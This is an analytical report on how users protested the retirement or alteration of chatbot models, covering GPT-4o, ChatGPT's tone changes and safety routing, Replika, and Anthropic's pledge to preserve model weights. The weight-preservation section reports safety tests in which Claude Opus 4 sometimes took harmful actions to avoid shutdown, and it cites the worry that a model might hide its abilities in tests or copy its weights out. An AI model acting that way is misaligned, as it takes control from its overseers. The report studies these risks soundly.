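One famous reversal is a poor guide to what usually happens, so the table compares the GPT-4o case with other withdrawals since August 2025. The dates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages, except those of the two November 2026 announcements, which come from TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* and Blake (2026), *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. A dash means that the withdrawal does not appear to have drawn a large protest, though smaller complaints could easily have gone unreported.

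| Withdrawn | Notice | Planned or actual end | Protest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Voice Mode, ChatGPT | 30 days, from 7 August 2025 | Early September 2025 | Users asked to keep it | Postponed |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 93 days, from 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | – | Retired |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 15 days, from 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | Organised campaign | Retired |
| GPT-5.2, ChatGPT | 101 days, from 3 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 | – | Retired |
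| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 29 days, from 28 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | – | Retired |
| o3, ChatGPT | 90 days, from 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | – | No postponement announced |
| GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024, OpenAI's API | 184 days, from 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | – | Retired |
| Eight Claude models, Anthropic's API | 60 to 189 days | 5 January to 30 November 2026 | – | Retired |
| Standard and Advanced Voice, ChatGPT | Reported 11 November 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Complaints on Reddit and X | Pending |
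| GPT-5.6, ChatGPT | Reported 24 November 2026 | Date set | Users call GPT-6.2 inferior | Pending |

These records have gaps and inconsistencies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* put GPT-4.5's last day at 27 June, a day later than the ChatGPT notes. The ChatGPT notes up to 30 October 2026 contain no entry for GPT-5.5's retirement and none confirming that o3 left in August. Anthropic revises its list, which now recommends a model from October 2025 as the replacement for Claude 1, retired in November 2024. If Anthropic had quietly moved a retirement date, the current list might not show it.

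Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, is the least known case. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would end the mode in 30 days. On 9 September, the company said it had heard that the mode was "special to some folks" and would keep it while it dealt with feedback about the replacement, Advanced Voice. If the mode ends on 11 December 2026 as planned, it will have lasted about 15 months past its original end date. GPT-4o's subscribers campaigned far more visibly and gained about six months.

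The dates for the other models that OpenAI removed and restored in August 2025 also give no sign that the campaign to keep GPT-4o delayed its second retirement. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, although they had no comparable campaign. GPT-4.5 lasted 318 days after 12 August, and o3 was due to last 379, against 185 for GPT-4o. If months of campaigning had delayed GPT-4o's retirement, one would expect it to outlast at least some of the others. OpenAI may otherwise have dropped GPT-4o even sooner, perhaps because it had already admitted that the model sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

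Anthropic's users have mourned models too. Platformer reports that about 200 people held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025, with eulogies and a mock resurrection. According to Anthropic's list, Claude Sonnet 3 had left the API twelve days earlier, after six months' notice. The mourners made no organised demands, and Anthropic did not return the model to its API. Anthropic then retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026.

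### What set the reversals apart

User pressure clearly reversed only two withdrawals in the table's period, GPT-4o's first removal and the first attempt to end Standard Voice. In both cases OpenAI accepted, at least in public, that the replacement was not yet good enough. It was still repairing GPT-5 when it restored GPT-4o, and it kept Standard Voice while it worked on complaints about Advanced Voice. Surprise does not explain both reversals, since Standard Voice's users had 30 days' notice, and neither does the size of the campaign.

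Timing may also matter. Both decisions came within five weeks of the GPT-5 launch, when OpenAI had just seen how badly a sudden change could go and had good reason to avoid a second embarrassment. Two cases from one company in one summer aren't enough to separate these explanations.

GPT-5.6 may offer a better test. Its users say GPT-6.2 is worse, which is close to what GPT-4o's users said about GPT-5. The pattern suggests that OpenAI could postpone the retirement if it comes to agree with them, but complaints alone will probably not delay it if OpenAI thinks GPT-6.2 is good enough.

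### How strong a constraint six months was

The August backlash delayed GPT-4o's retirement for subscribers but changed nothing for free users. OpenAI could still decide how long the delay would last, which models would replace GPT-4o, and what evidence would justify ending the delay.

The delay also suited OpenAI in some ways. Many protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o for good, but OpenAI described subscribers as asking for more time to move their work. It could grant that request and still retire the model once the new tone controls were ready.

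If between 250,000 and 810,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day and each paid $20 a month, they brought in about $5 million to $16 million a month. That is a rough upper limit on what OpenAI could have lost if they left. Some paid more than $20, but OpenAI would have lost the full amount only if all of them had cancelled, so the real loss was probably a fraction of it. OpenAI could weigh that loss against the cost of supporting the model.

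The August backlash may have had a more lasting effect on how much notice users get. Before it, OpenAI had given ChatGPT users 20 days' warning that it would remove GPT-4 and no warning for GPT-4o. Heath reported in the week of the reversal that OpenAI would stop removing old models without warning. By November it was giving GPT-5's users three months, and the 90-day rule followed. OpenAI might have adopted the rule anyway as its releases became more frequent, but the order of events and Turley's admission make the backlash a likely cause.

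The rule makes each model release more expensive for OpenAI, which has to run old and new versions side by side. For about a week in March 2026, ChatGPT offered models from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 at once. The rule is also loose, since OpenAI says only that models will "generally" stay for 90 days. It gave about 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the models it had restored.

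## Changing how a model behaves against protest

Developers change how a model behaves far more often than they retire one. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that by May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Users rarely see the old and new versions side by side, so many notice only that the replies feel different.

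If backlash has made developers hesitant about such changes, companies might reverse updates after complaints, make changes optional, introduce them in stages or admit regret. Employees might also describe plans that managers dropped for fear of users' anger. But each of these signs could have another explanation. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, with no sign of a protest. A company can also regret how it handled one change without hesitating to make another.

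### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI said the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

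Part of the cause was OpenAI's use of user feedback in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

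Before the release, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds that users in the trial were also more likely to come back each day. That detail comes from four employees, but OpenAI's own account confirms the rest.

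By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Complaints were very probably the main reason. The company's tests had looked good and it had already overruled its own staff, so the main thing that had changed since Friday was the public reaction. OpenAI also mentions unspecified "internal signals" from those two days.

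The complaints pushed OpenAI towards safety and its own stated policy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the flattery clearly went against the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Giving way was fairly easy because OpenAI had no reason to defend the behaviour and still had the earlier version.

But OpenAI went back only one step, to a version from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which include the March one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users who found the April model absurd accepted, or did not notice, a milder form of the same fault, which remained in the default model until August.

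The episode also shows why user preferences are a poor guide on their own. Users liked the flattering version in the trial, and their thumbs-up ratings had helped produce it. The people who complained may have been a different group, or the same people judging a week of praise instead of a single reply.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well, and to sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also promised to announce subtle changes and explain their known limitations. These promises constrain OpenAI slightly, because they make each update a little slower and more expensive, but the constraint mostly helps safety.

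### A warmer GPT-5 and adjustable tone

Four months later, users made the opposite complaint. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and many users found it cold. On 15 August OpenAI announced a warmer version that would add small touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but it published no figures with the announcement.

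Some users disliked the warmer version too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported an immediate backlash. On OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who was about to build GPT-5 into a product started a thread called *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* and complained that replies had started to include "Great question!"

No default could have satisfied both groups. OpenAI had written in April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. Its answer was to let people adjust the tone. Altman said in August that users would soon be able to do so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In November the company introduced styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky, iAfrica reported. In December, after some users complained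 about the tone of the new GPT-5.2, it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each can be set to more, less or default.

These controls let OpenAI keep a change to the default tone while users who object move their own setting back towards what they liked. This weakens protests about tone, because the company can direct dissatisfied users to the Personalization menu. OpenAI also no longer has to choose a single tone for everyone, which caused the trouble in both April and August.

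But a warmth setting can't bring back a different model, so people who were attached to GPT-4o in particular had little reason to accept the controls as a substitute. Many of them kept protesting after December.

### Sensitive conversations sent to other models

In September 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that its router could pass messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT's most attached users were bound to dislike this. Subscribers who had regained GPT-4o in August now found that another model might answer their most personal messages.

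OpenAI had announced part of this plan before anybody protested. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The Decoder noted that the announcement referred to "acute distress", while the system OpenAI was testing later that month covered sensitive and emotional topics more broadly. Users could detect a switch only by asking ChatGPT which model was answering.

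The protesters objected to the secrecy at least as much as to the replies. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that was now just for show. In a public statement, which Willison (2025) copied on 28 September, Turley explained that the system was a test, that it worked message by message, and that any switch was temporary, but he did not offer a way to turn the system off.

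OpenAI kept the routing. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its quicker model, to recognise distress better, and began sending messages showing distress there instead of to the slower reasoning models. This probably made the switch less disruptive, but OpenAI gave quality and speed as its reasons, and protesters still didn't get replies from the model they had picked. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update, which the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%, as measured by OpenAI against its own standard.

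When OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users in December 2025, Storyboard18 concluded that the safeguard for emotional conversations was "no longer in place", which may overstate the change. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default for these users, could now handle such conversations well enough. It later kept a safety exception for Plus and Pro subscribers, which suggests that it had not given up the idea of such a safeguard.

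OpenAI most likely held firm because it had more to fear from relaxing this policy than from angry subscribers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued the company. By November it faced five lawsuits over deaths. A few thousand cancelled subscriptions would have been a small loss beside those cases, though OpenAI hasn't said it made this comparison.

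### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In an older case, a much smaller company gave way on a change that it had partly justified by safety. Its app, Replika, lets people create an AI companion. By early 2023 many subscribers used it for sexual conversation, which they called erotic roleplay.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI supplied Replika's language model at the time, and its staff argued over whether it should. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content.

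In early February 2023, Replika's companions began refusing erotic roleplay. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The order probably affected the timing, but it applied only to Italy and Luka changed the app everywhere, so it can't fully explain the change.

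Users protested loudly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study which found that about 37% of Replika users described their companion as a partner, and that users reported feeling loss and betrayal after the app changed. In late March 2023 Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that only people who had joined before 1 February could go back to the version from the end of January.

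Luka restored the old behaviour for the people who had protested and kept the new rule for everybody who came later. It had to keep an old version running, but only for a group that could not grow. The compromise served the company better than it addressed the regulator's concern, since the users who regained erotic roleplay were the ones already attached to their companions. Because Luka sells companionship, it also depends on those users far more than OpenAI depends on the admirers of GPT-4o, which may be why seven weeks of protest achieved more at Replika than six months did at OpenAI.

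### Commercial pressure at OpenAI after GPT-5

Outsiders usually see only the outcome when a developer decides to change a model's behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a rare view of the pressure behind one such decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

In mid-October 2025, Sam Altman posted that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He used this to justify making ChatGPT friendlier and allowing adults to have erotic conversations with it, which OpenAI had previously prohibited. OpenAI also published an estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users.

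Four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. By their account, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Four sources who agree are good evidence that the message existed, but the newspaper did not reproduce it or the memo, so readers can't check its wording or see what else was in it.

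If the account is accurate, OpenAI was worried about people using ChatGPT less, which is different from worrying about a hashtag campaign. The worry fits Grant's finding that daily user numbers stopped growing in September. It also suggests that quiet users have more influence on a model's tone than those who protest. A person who finds GPT-5 dull and opens the app less often lowers the figures that Turley was trying to raise, even without joining a protest.

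The memo can't have prompted the tone controls, because Altman had already promised them in August. It may have affected how quickly they arrived, or how warm OpenAI was willing to let ChatGPT become. The story places both Altman's post and Turley's message in October without making clear which came first.

### What a warmer tone can cost

Conceding to users on tone may also change other parts of a model's behavior. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning. They then trained four open-weight models of different sizes and a 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

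They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and all had answers the researchers could check.

The warm versions made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks. With that increase, a model that used to get 10 questions in 100 wrong would get 17 or 18 wrong. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that range applies to worse conditions than a plain question.

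When the researchers added a sentence in which the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Sad or mistaken users particularly need correct replies, and they may also turn to a warm chatbot for comfort.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests as often as before. A developer who ran only the standard tests could easily miss the loss.

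These results don't show that OpenAI's warmer GPT-5 was less accurate, since the company has more elaborate training methods than the researchers used and could reward accuracy and warmth together. OpenAI also doesn't always use training to change tone. It described its January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 as an update to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. When the researchers asked for warmth through such instructions, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Still, a company that makes its model warmer under pressure should expect some risk to accuracy, and OpenAI gave its August 2025 assurance about sycophancy without the data others would need to check it.

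### Whether newer models lost GPT-4o's empathy

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman tried to measure this. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family, and an AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities:

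| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores are nearly identical. If the models did not differ, chance would produce differences this large about one time in nine. The differences in the other two rows are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that a user was in danger, and GPT-4o was more careful to leave medical or personal decisions to professionals.

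Some serious failures don't show in the averages. In the conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, where it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in the conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for safety of advice against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

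Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what they had lost. They suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, and that users remembered its best moments and forgot the rest. The empathy scores give this explanation little support. GPT-4o's scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, yet o4-mini attracted no campaign.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that the researchers gave every model the same short instructions, which included the words "be warm". If GPT-5-mini is colder than GPT-4o by default, that instruction would tend to hide the difference, and users were complaining about default behavior. The protesters had moved to larger models, such as GPT-5.2, not to GPT-5-mini. It is also unclear whether the researchers tested the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, since the dated versions available to programmers were from 2024.

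The judge is another reason for doubt, because it was part of a commercial product from a company that the first author founded, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. All three models also scored close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, which may be too near the maximum to show a difference that a daily user would feel.

The scores don't match the complaint, but they don't refute it either, because users may have meant something by "empathy" that the scores don't capture, such as playfulness, praise or a familiar way of speaking. Keeman and Keeman cite earlier research in which people rated GPT-4's replies as about 31% more empathetic than those of humans, although much of the advantage came from flattery, emoji and stock reassurance, which people can sincerely miss.

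The finding on crisis detection is better supported, because a separate study reached a similar result. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media compared GPT-4o with the full GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the study found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. For some of the users who most wanted GPT-4o back, its return probably meant the chatbot was less likely to notice an emergency, but also less likely to give them risky advice.

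### Have developers become hesitant?

OpenAI has not slowed down. Its release notes record five changes of tone or style to its everyday models between January and May 2026:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's description, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends, smoother conversation |
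| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, fewer long or heavily bulleted replies |

That many changes in about four months equals the number of major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, though some of the 2026 changes were surely smaller. The most telling change came in February, when OpenAI made its default model more measured three days before it removed GPT-4o, while thousands of people were protesting that the newer models were already too cold.

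The company has also made some changes with little notice. On 10 January 2026 and again on 3 February, it reduced the default time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem, according to its release notes, but the entry listing both reductions is dated 4 February. The five entries on tone describe improvements but no known limitations, despite OpenAI's promise after the April rollback.

OpenAI also eases changes of tone for paying customers by keeping old models available for about 90 days. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, subscribers could stay on GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. Free users did not have that choice. The overlap gives objectors time to adjust and gives OpenAI a reason not to reverse the change.

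Complaints stopped only the April 2025 update outright. They also led OpenAI to make GPT-5's tone warmer and Replika to restore its old behaviour for existing users, but OpenAI kept the routing of sensitive conversations. OpenAI gave way readily when the request matched its own policy or when a menu setting could meet most of it. It refused when the request would have removed a safeguard during a wave of lawsuits. Replika fits this pattern less well, because Luka restored a behaviour that a regulator had just called risky for vulnerable people.

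Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe a manager dropping a safer personality for fear of a backlash, which would be the best proof of hesitancy. In their closest example, OpenAI's safety researchers drew on a study published in March 2025 to propose reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that the idea lapsed until months later, when reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The researchers' doubts arose before GPT-5 existed, and the three employees who described them mentioned colleagues' objections to the study's size and design, but not angry users.

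## Promises to keep old models and demands for their weights

Users who fail to prevent a model's retirement can still ask the developer to keep its weights, or to publish them so that other people can run the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 not to delete the weights of its released models, although its users had never protested on the scale of #Keep4o. OpenAI's users have made both requests and, according to people following the campaign, have had no answer.

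### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's pledge of 4 November 2025 covers the models it has released to the public and any model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic guarantees preservation only for the company's lifetime, and it named nobody to take over the weights if it fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that it could promise to find such a successor. He otherwise welcomes the pledge, which he assumes put Anthropic's existing practice into writing.

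Anthropic also promised to interview models when it deprecates them. Its staff ask a model about its development and use, and try to draw out any preferences about how the company should build future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts, with its own analysis, alongside the weights. It tried this on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring the model. The model's answers were mostly neutral about retirement, but it asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page for those users.

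It is hard to know what such an interview measures. Mowshowitz quotes several people who talk to these models at length and found the neutral answers implausible. They suspected that Claude models respond more guardedly to Anthropic's own staff, and one proposed using trusted outsiders as interviewers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that outsiders see the "real" model either. A long emotional chat can also affect a model's replies, making them more expressive.

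Anthropic remains free to stop serving its models, and it did not promise to grant requests recorded in a model's interview. It called the pledge "a small and low-cost first step", which seems a fair description.

### Were users the reason?

Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Users who value a particular model lose it, even if its successor is more capable. Researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones. The model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though Anthropic describes this as the most speculative of the four. Some Claude models have also behaved badly in safety tests when they faced replacement.

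In those tests, Anthropic gives a model a fictional scenario in which the company is about to take it offline. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured arguing for its survival by ethical means, but when the scenario left no such option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will resist replacement less if replacement is less final. Mowshowitz adds that future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones, so keeping the promise could affect their behaviour. That is plausible, but Anthropic's announcement reports no test of whether knowing about the pledge makes a model behave better.

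Protesters could claim some credit for Anthropic's pledge because it came three months after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, when AI companies had just seen how strongly users can react. But Anthropic mentioned neither GPT-4o nor any protest.

The pledge would also have made sense without user pressure. Storage costs so little that research alone justifies keeping old weights. Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismissed two of the four reasons given for the pledge as "bizarre science fiction" but still supported archiving the weights without reservation. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic was already keeping them, user pressure can at most have helped turn an existing practice into a public promise. By Anthropic's account, even the support page, the one measure aimed directly at attached users, came out of the interview with Sonnet 3.6.

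### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. It announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its chat app could keep using the model, and that others could apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. Opus 3 is therefore still much more available than GPT-4o, which ChatGPT subscribers cannot select.

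Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter. In the retirement interview, the model's answers expressed interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users, and the interviewers suggested a blog. Anthropic planned to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays without editing them, but reserve the right to veto any of them.

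Users had more influence on the decision to keep offering Opus 3 than on the original pledge. Anthropic said it chose the model partly because it was interesting to study and partly because many people inside and outside the company loved it. Researchers could have managed with API access on request, so offering the model to every paying subscriber mainly serves people who enjoy talking to it. But Anthropic was responding to affection more than to protest, and it was free to choose the model, the terms and the date. It has set no end date but has not guaranteed that the arrangement will last.

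Anthropic warned that it was "not committing to similar actions for every model". It has since retired seven more models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November, and does not appear to have announced anything similar for them. Its list of retirements in early December shows no special arrangement for any of the seven, but that isn't conclusive, because the list does not mention the one for Opus 3 either.

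Cost probably explains much of the difference. The same list had sixteen active models and two awaiting retirement. Keeping the seven retired models would have lengthened it by more than a third and, by Anthropic's reckoning, raised the cost in proportion. This is only a rough guide, because some of the sixteen may share most of their weights. Still, a developer can afford an exception for one popular model but might not be able to afford keeping them all.

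### The case against promising never to delete

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts most of Anthropic's reasons but thinks it should not have made the promise. He considers companies' pre-release tests for dangerous abilities unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. Users have also kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. He imagines Anthropic discovering, after releasing a model, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic would switch it off, but if it kept the weights, a thief could steal them or an AI system could copy them out of the company's computers. Häggström argues that if the danger were severe enough, Anthropic ought to break its promise and destroy the weights.

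A reader replied under the essay that Anthropic could move the weights to a guarded facility with no network connection, let researchers study them there, and perhaps set a date for destroying them. Offline storage would address much of the worry about theft without breaking the pledge, but a deletion date would break it. Häggström's case is also weaker if the company has newer models with the same dangerous ability, because it would have to guard those weights anyway and deleting the old ones would reduce the risk only a little.

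He still has a point about the wording, since Anthropic wrote no exception for emergencies. Users who want Opus 3 preserved would probably not object to one. The problem is with the safety tests. An emergency exception would remove the reassurance for models that Anthropic judges dangerous, which are the ones it least wants to resist being shut down.

Häggström would not count this as a loss, because he rejects the reasoning about shutdown altogether. He says a company that adopts a policy for fear of how its AI might otherwise react should not have built that AI. Mowshowitz disagrees. He thinks models will take account of how people treat other models, much as people judge someone by how they treat the powerless, and that companies should build a record of acting well. The two are partly answering different questions, since Häggström's objection concerns whether to develop such a model at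 all and gives little guidance to a company that already has one.

### What campaigners ask of OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published a promise like Anthropic's. A user asked for a clear policy on what happens to a model's weights after deprecation in a thread on its developer forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*. OpenAI must have kept some versions of GPT-4o, since it planned to serve two of the 2024 snapshots to API customers until January 2027. The version that ChatGPT users knew has been unavailable since February 2026, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it still exists.

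The most popular petition to OpenAI, begun in April 2025, asked it to keep GPT-4o available. By 11 October 2026 it had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI. Petitions for the weights have attracted far fewer people. *Save GPT-4o*, started by supporters on 1 February 2026, asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research and not to delete the model. It had 463 signatures in May and 472 in October. Jacqui Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o*, begun in August 2025, had 1,966 in May 2026. People may not read petitions closely before signing, but a gap this wide is consistent with Wu's finding that few #keep4o posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use.

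Most users could do little with the weights. They would have to rent or buy several expensive chips, or wait for another company to offer the model, and they would lose the app and their saved conversations. Publishing the weights appeals most to organisers and technically skilled users who no longer expect OpenAI to restore access.

In late July 2026 the opensource4o coalition, led by an Austrian digital rights group, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work. If OpenAI was still undecided, the coalition wanted it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's August 2024 safety report had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action.

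Those ratings are weak support for releasing this version because they predate it by seven months and don't cover the harm people have blamed on the model. QbitAI notes that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. If the coalition means the late March 2025 update, it is also asking for one of the versions Altman called too sycophantic. OpenAI could not correct copies that people had already downloaded.

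On 7 October 2026 a long-standing campaigner who posts as BlueBeba proposed an archive policy for all of OpenAI's retired models. OpenAI would publish GPT-4o's finished weights under a suitable licence but keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI was retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

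OpenAI can reasonably retire a model and also decline to release its weights. The model may have too few users to justify the cost of running it, while competitors could still learn a fair amount about its design from the weights.

QbitAI reported on 11 October that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, a May 2026 document by another group of campaigners, had made the same complaint and proposed restoring access to old models or creating a paid tier for them. OpenAI loses little by staying silent. Promising not to delete GPT-4o would have been easy and would have met one of the coalition's demands, but it might also have encouraged campaigners to press for the rest.

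The *Save GPT-4o* petitioners cite Anthropic's pledge as a precedent for releasing weights, but Anthropic pledged only to keep them. They also write that Anthropic recognised "morally relevant bonds" between users and models, whereas Anthropic applied "morally relevant" to preferences and experiences that the models might have.

### Storing, serving and publishing

The options differ mostly in what they would cost a developer and in whether it could change its mind later:

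| Option | Main cost | Can the developer reverse it? | Control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the weights | Disk space and protection against theft | Yes, by deleting them, unless it has promised not to | Complete, since nobody else can run the model |
| Serve the model privately to chosen customers or researchers | Some chips and staff time, less if users accept delays | Yes, subject to any contract | Decides who has access, and can monitor, change or stop the model |
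| Serve the model publicly | Chips ready at all hours, support and safety monitoring | Yes, at the risk of another protest | Can change, filter or stop the model for everyone |
| Publish the weights | Little to run, but competitors can study the design | No | None over the copies, apart from suing people who break the licence |

Storing a model is cheap because it needs no chips. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but Damore's petition gives an estimate of 200 billion to 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they would take up 400 gigabytes to one terabyte, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Serving the model requires holding all the weights in chip memory. Nvidia's widely used H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single running copy would occupy five to thirteen of these chips, even when nobody was using it.

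A developer could save money by loading an old model only when somebody asks for it. Mowshowitz explains that loading a model each time is slow and expensive, while keeping a copy ready means paying for idle chips. The developer also has to keep the old model compatible with newer systems. He says he doesn't know the total cost even to within a factor of ten. He would still like companies to keep their major models available, if necessary at a high price and with poorer performance, because some people care about them a great deal and researchers need them.

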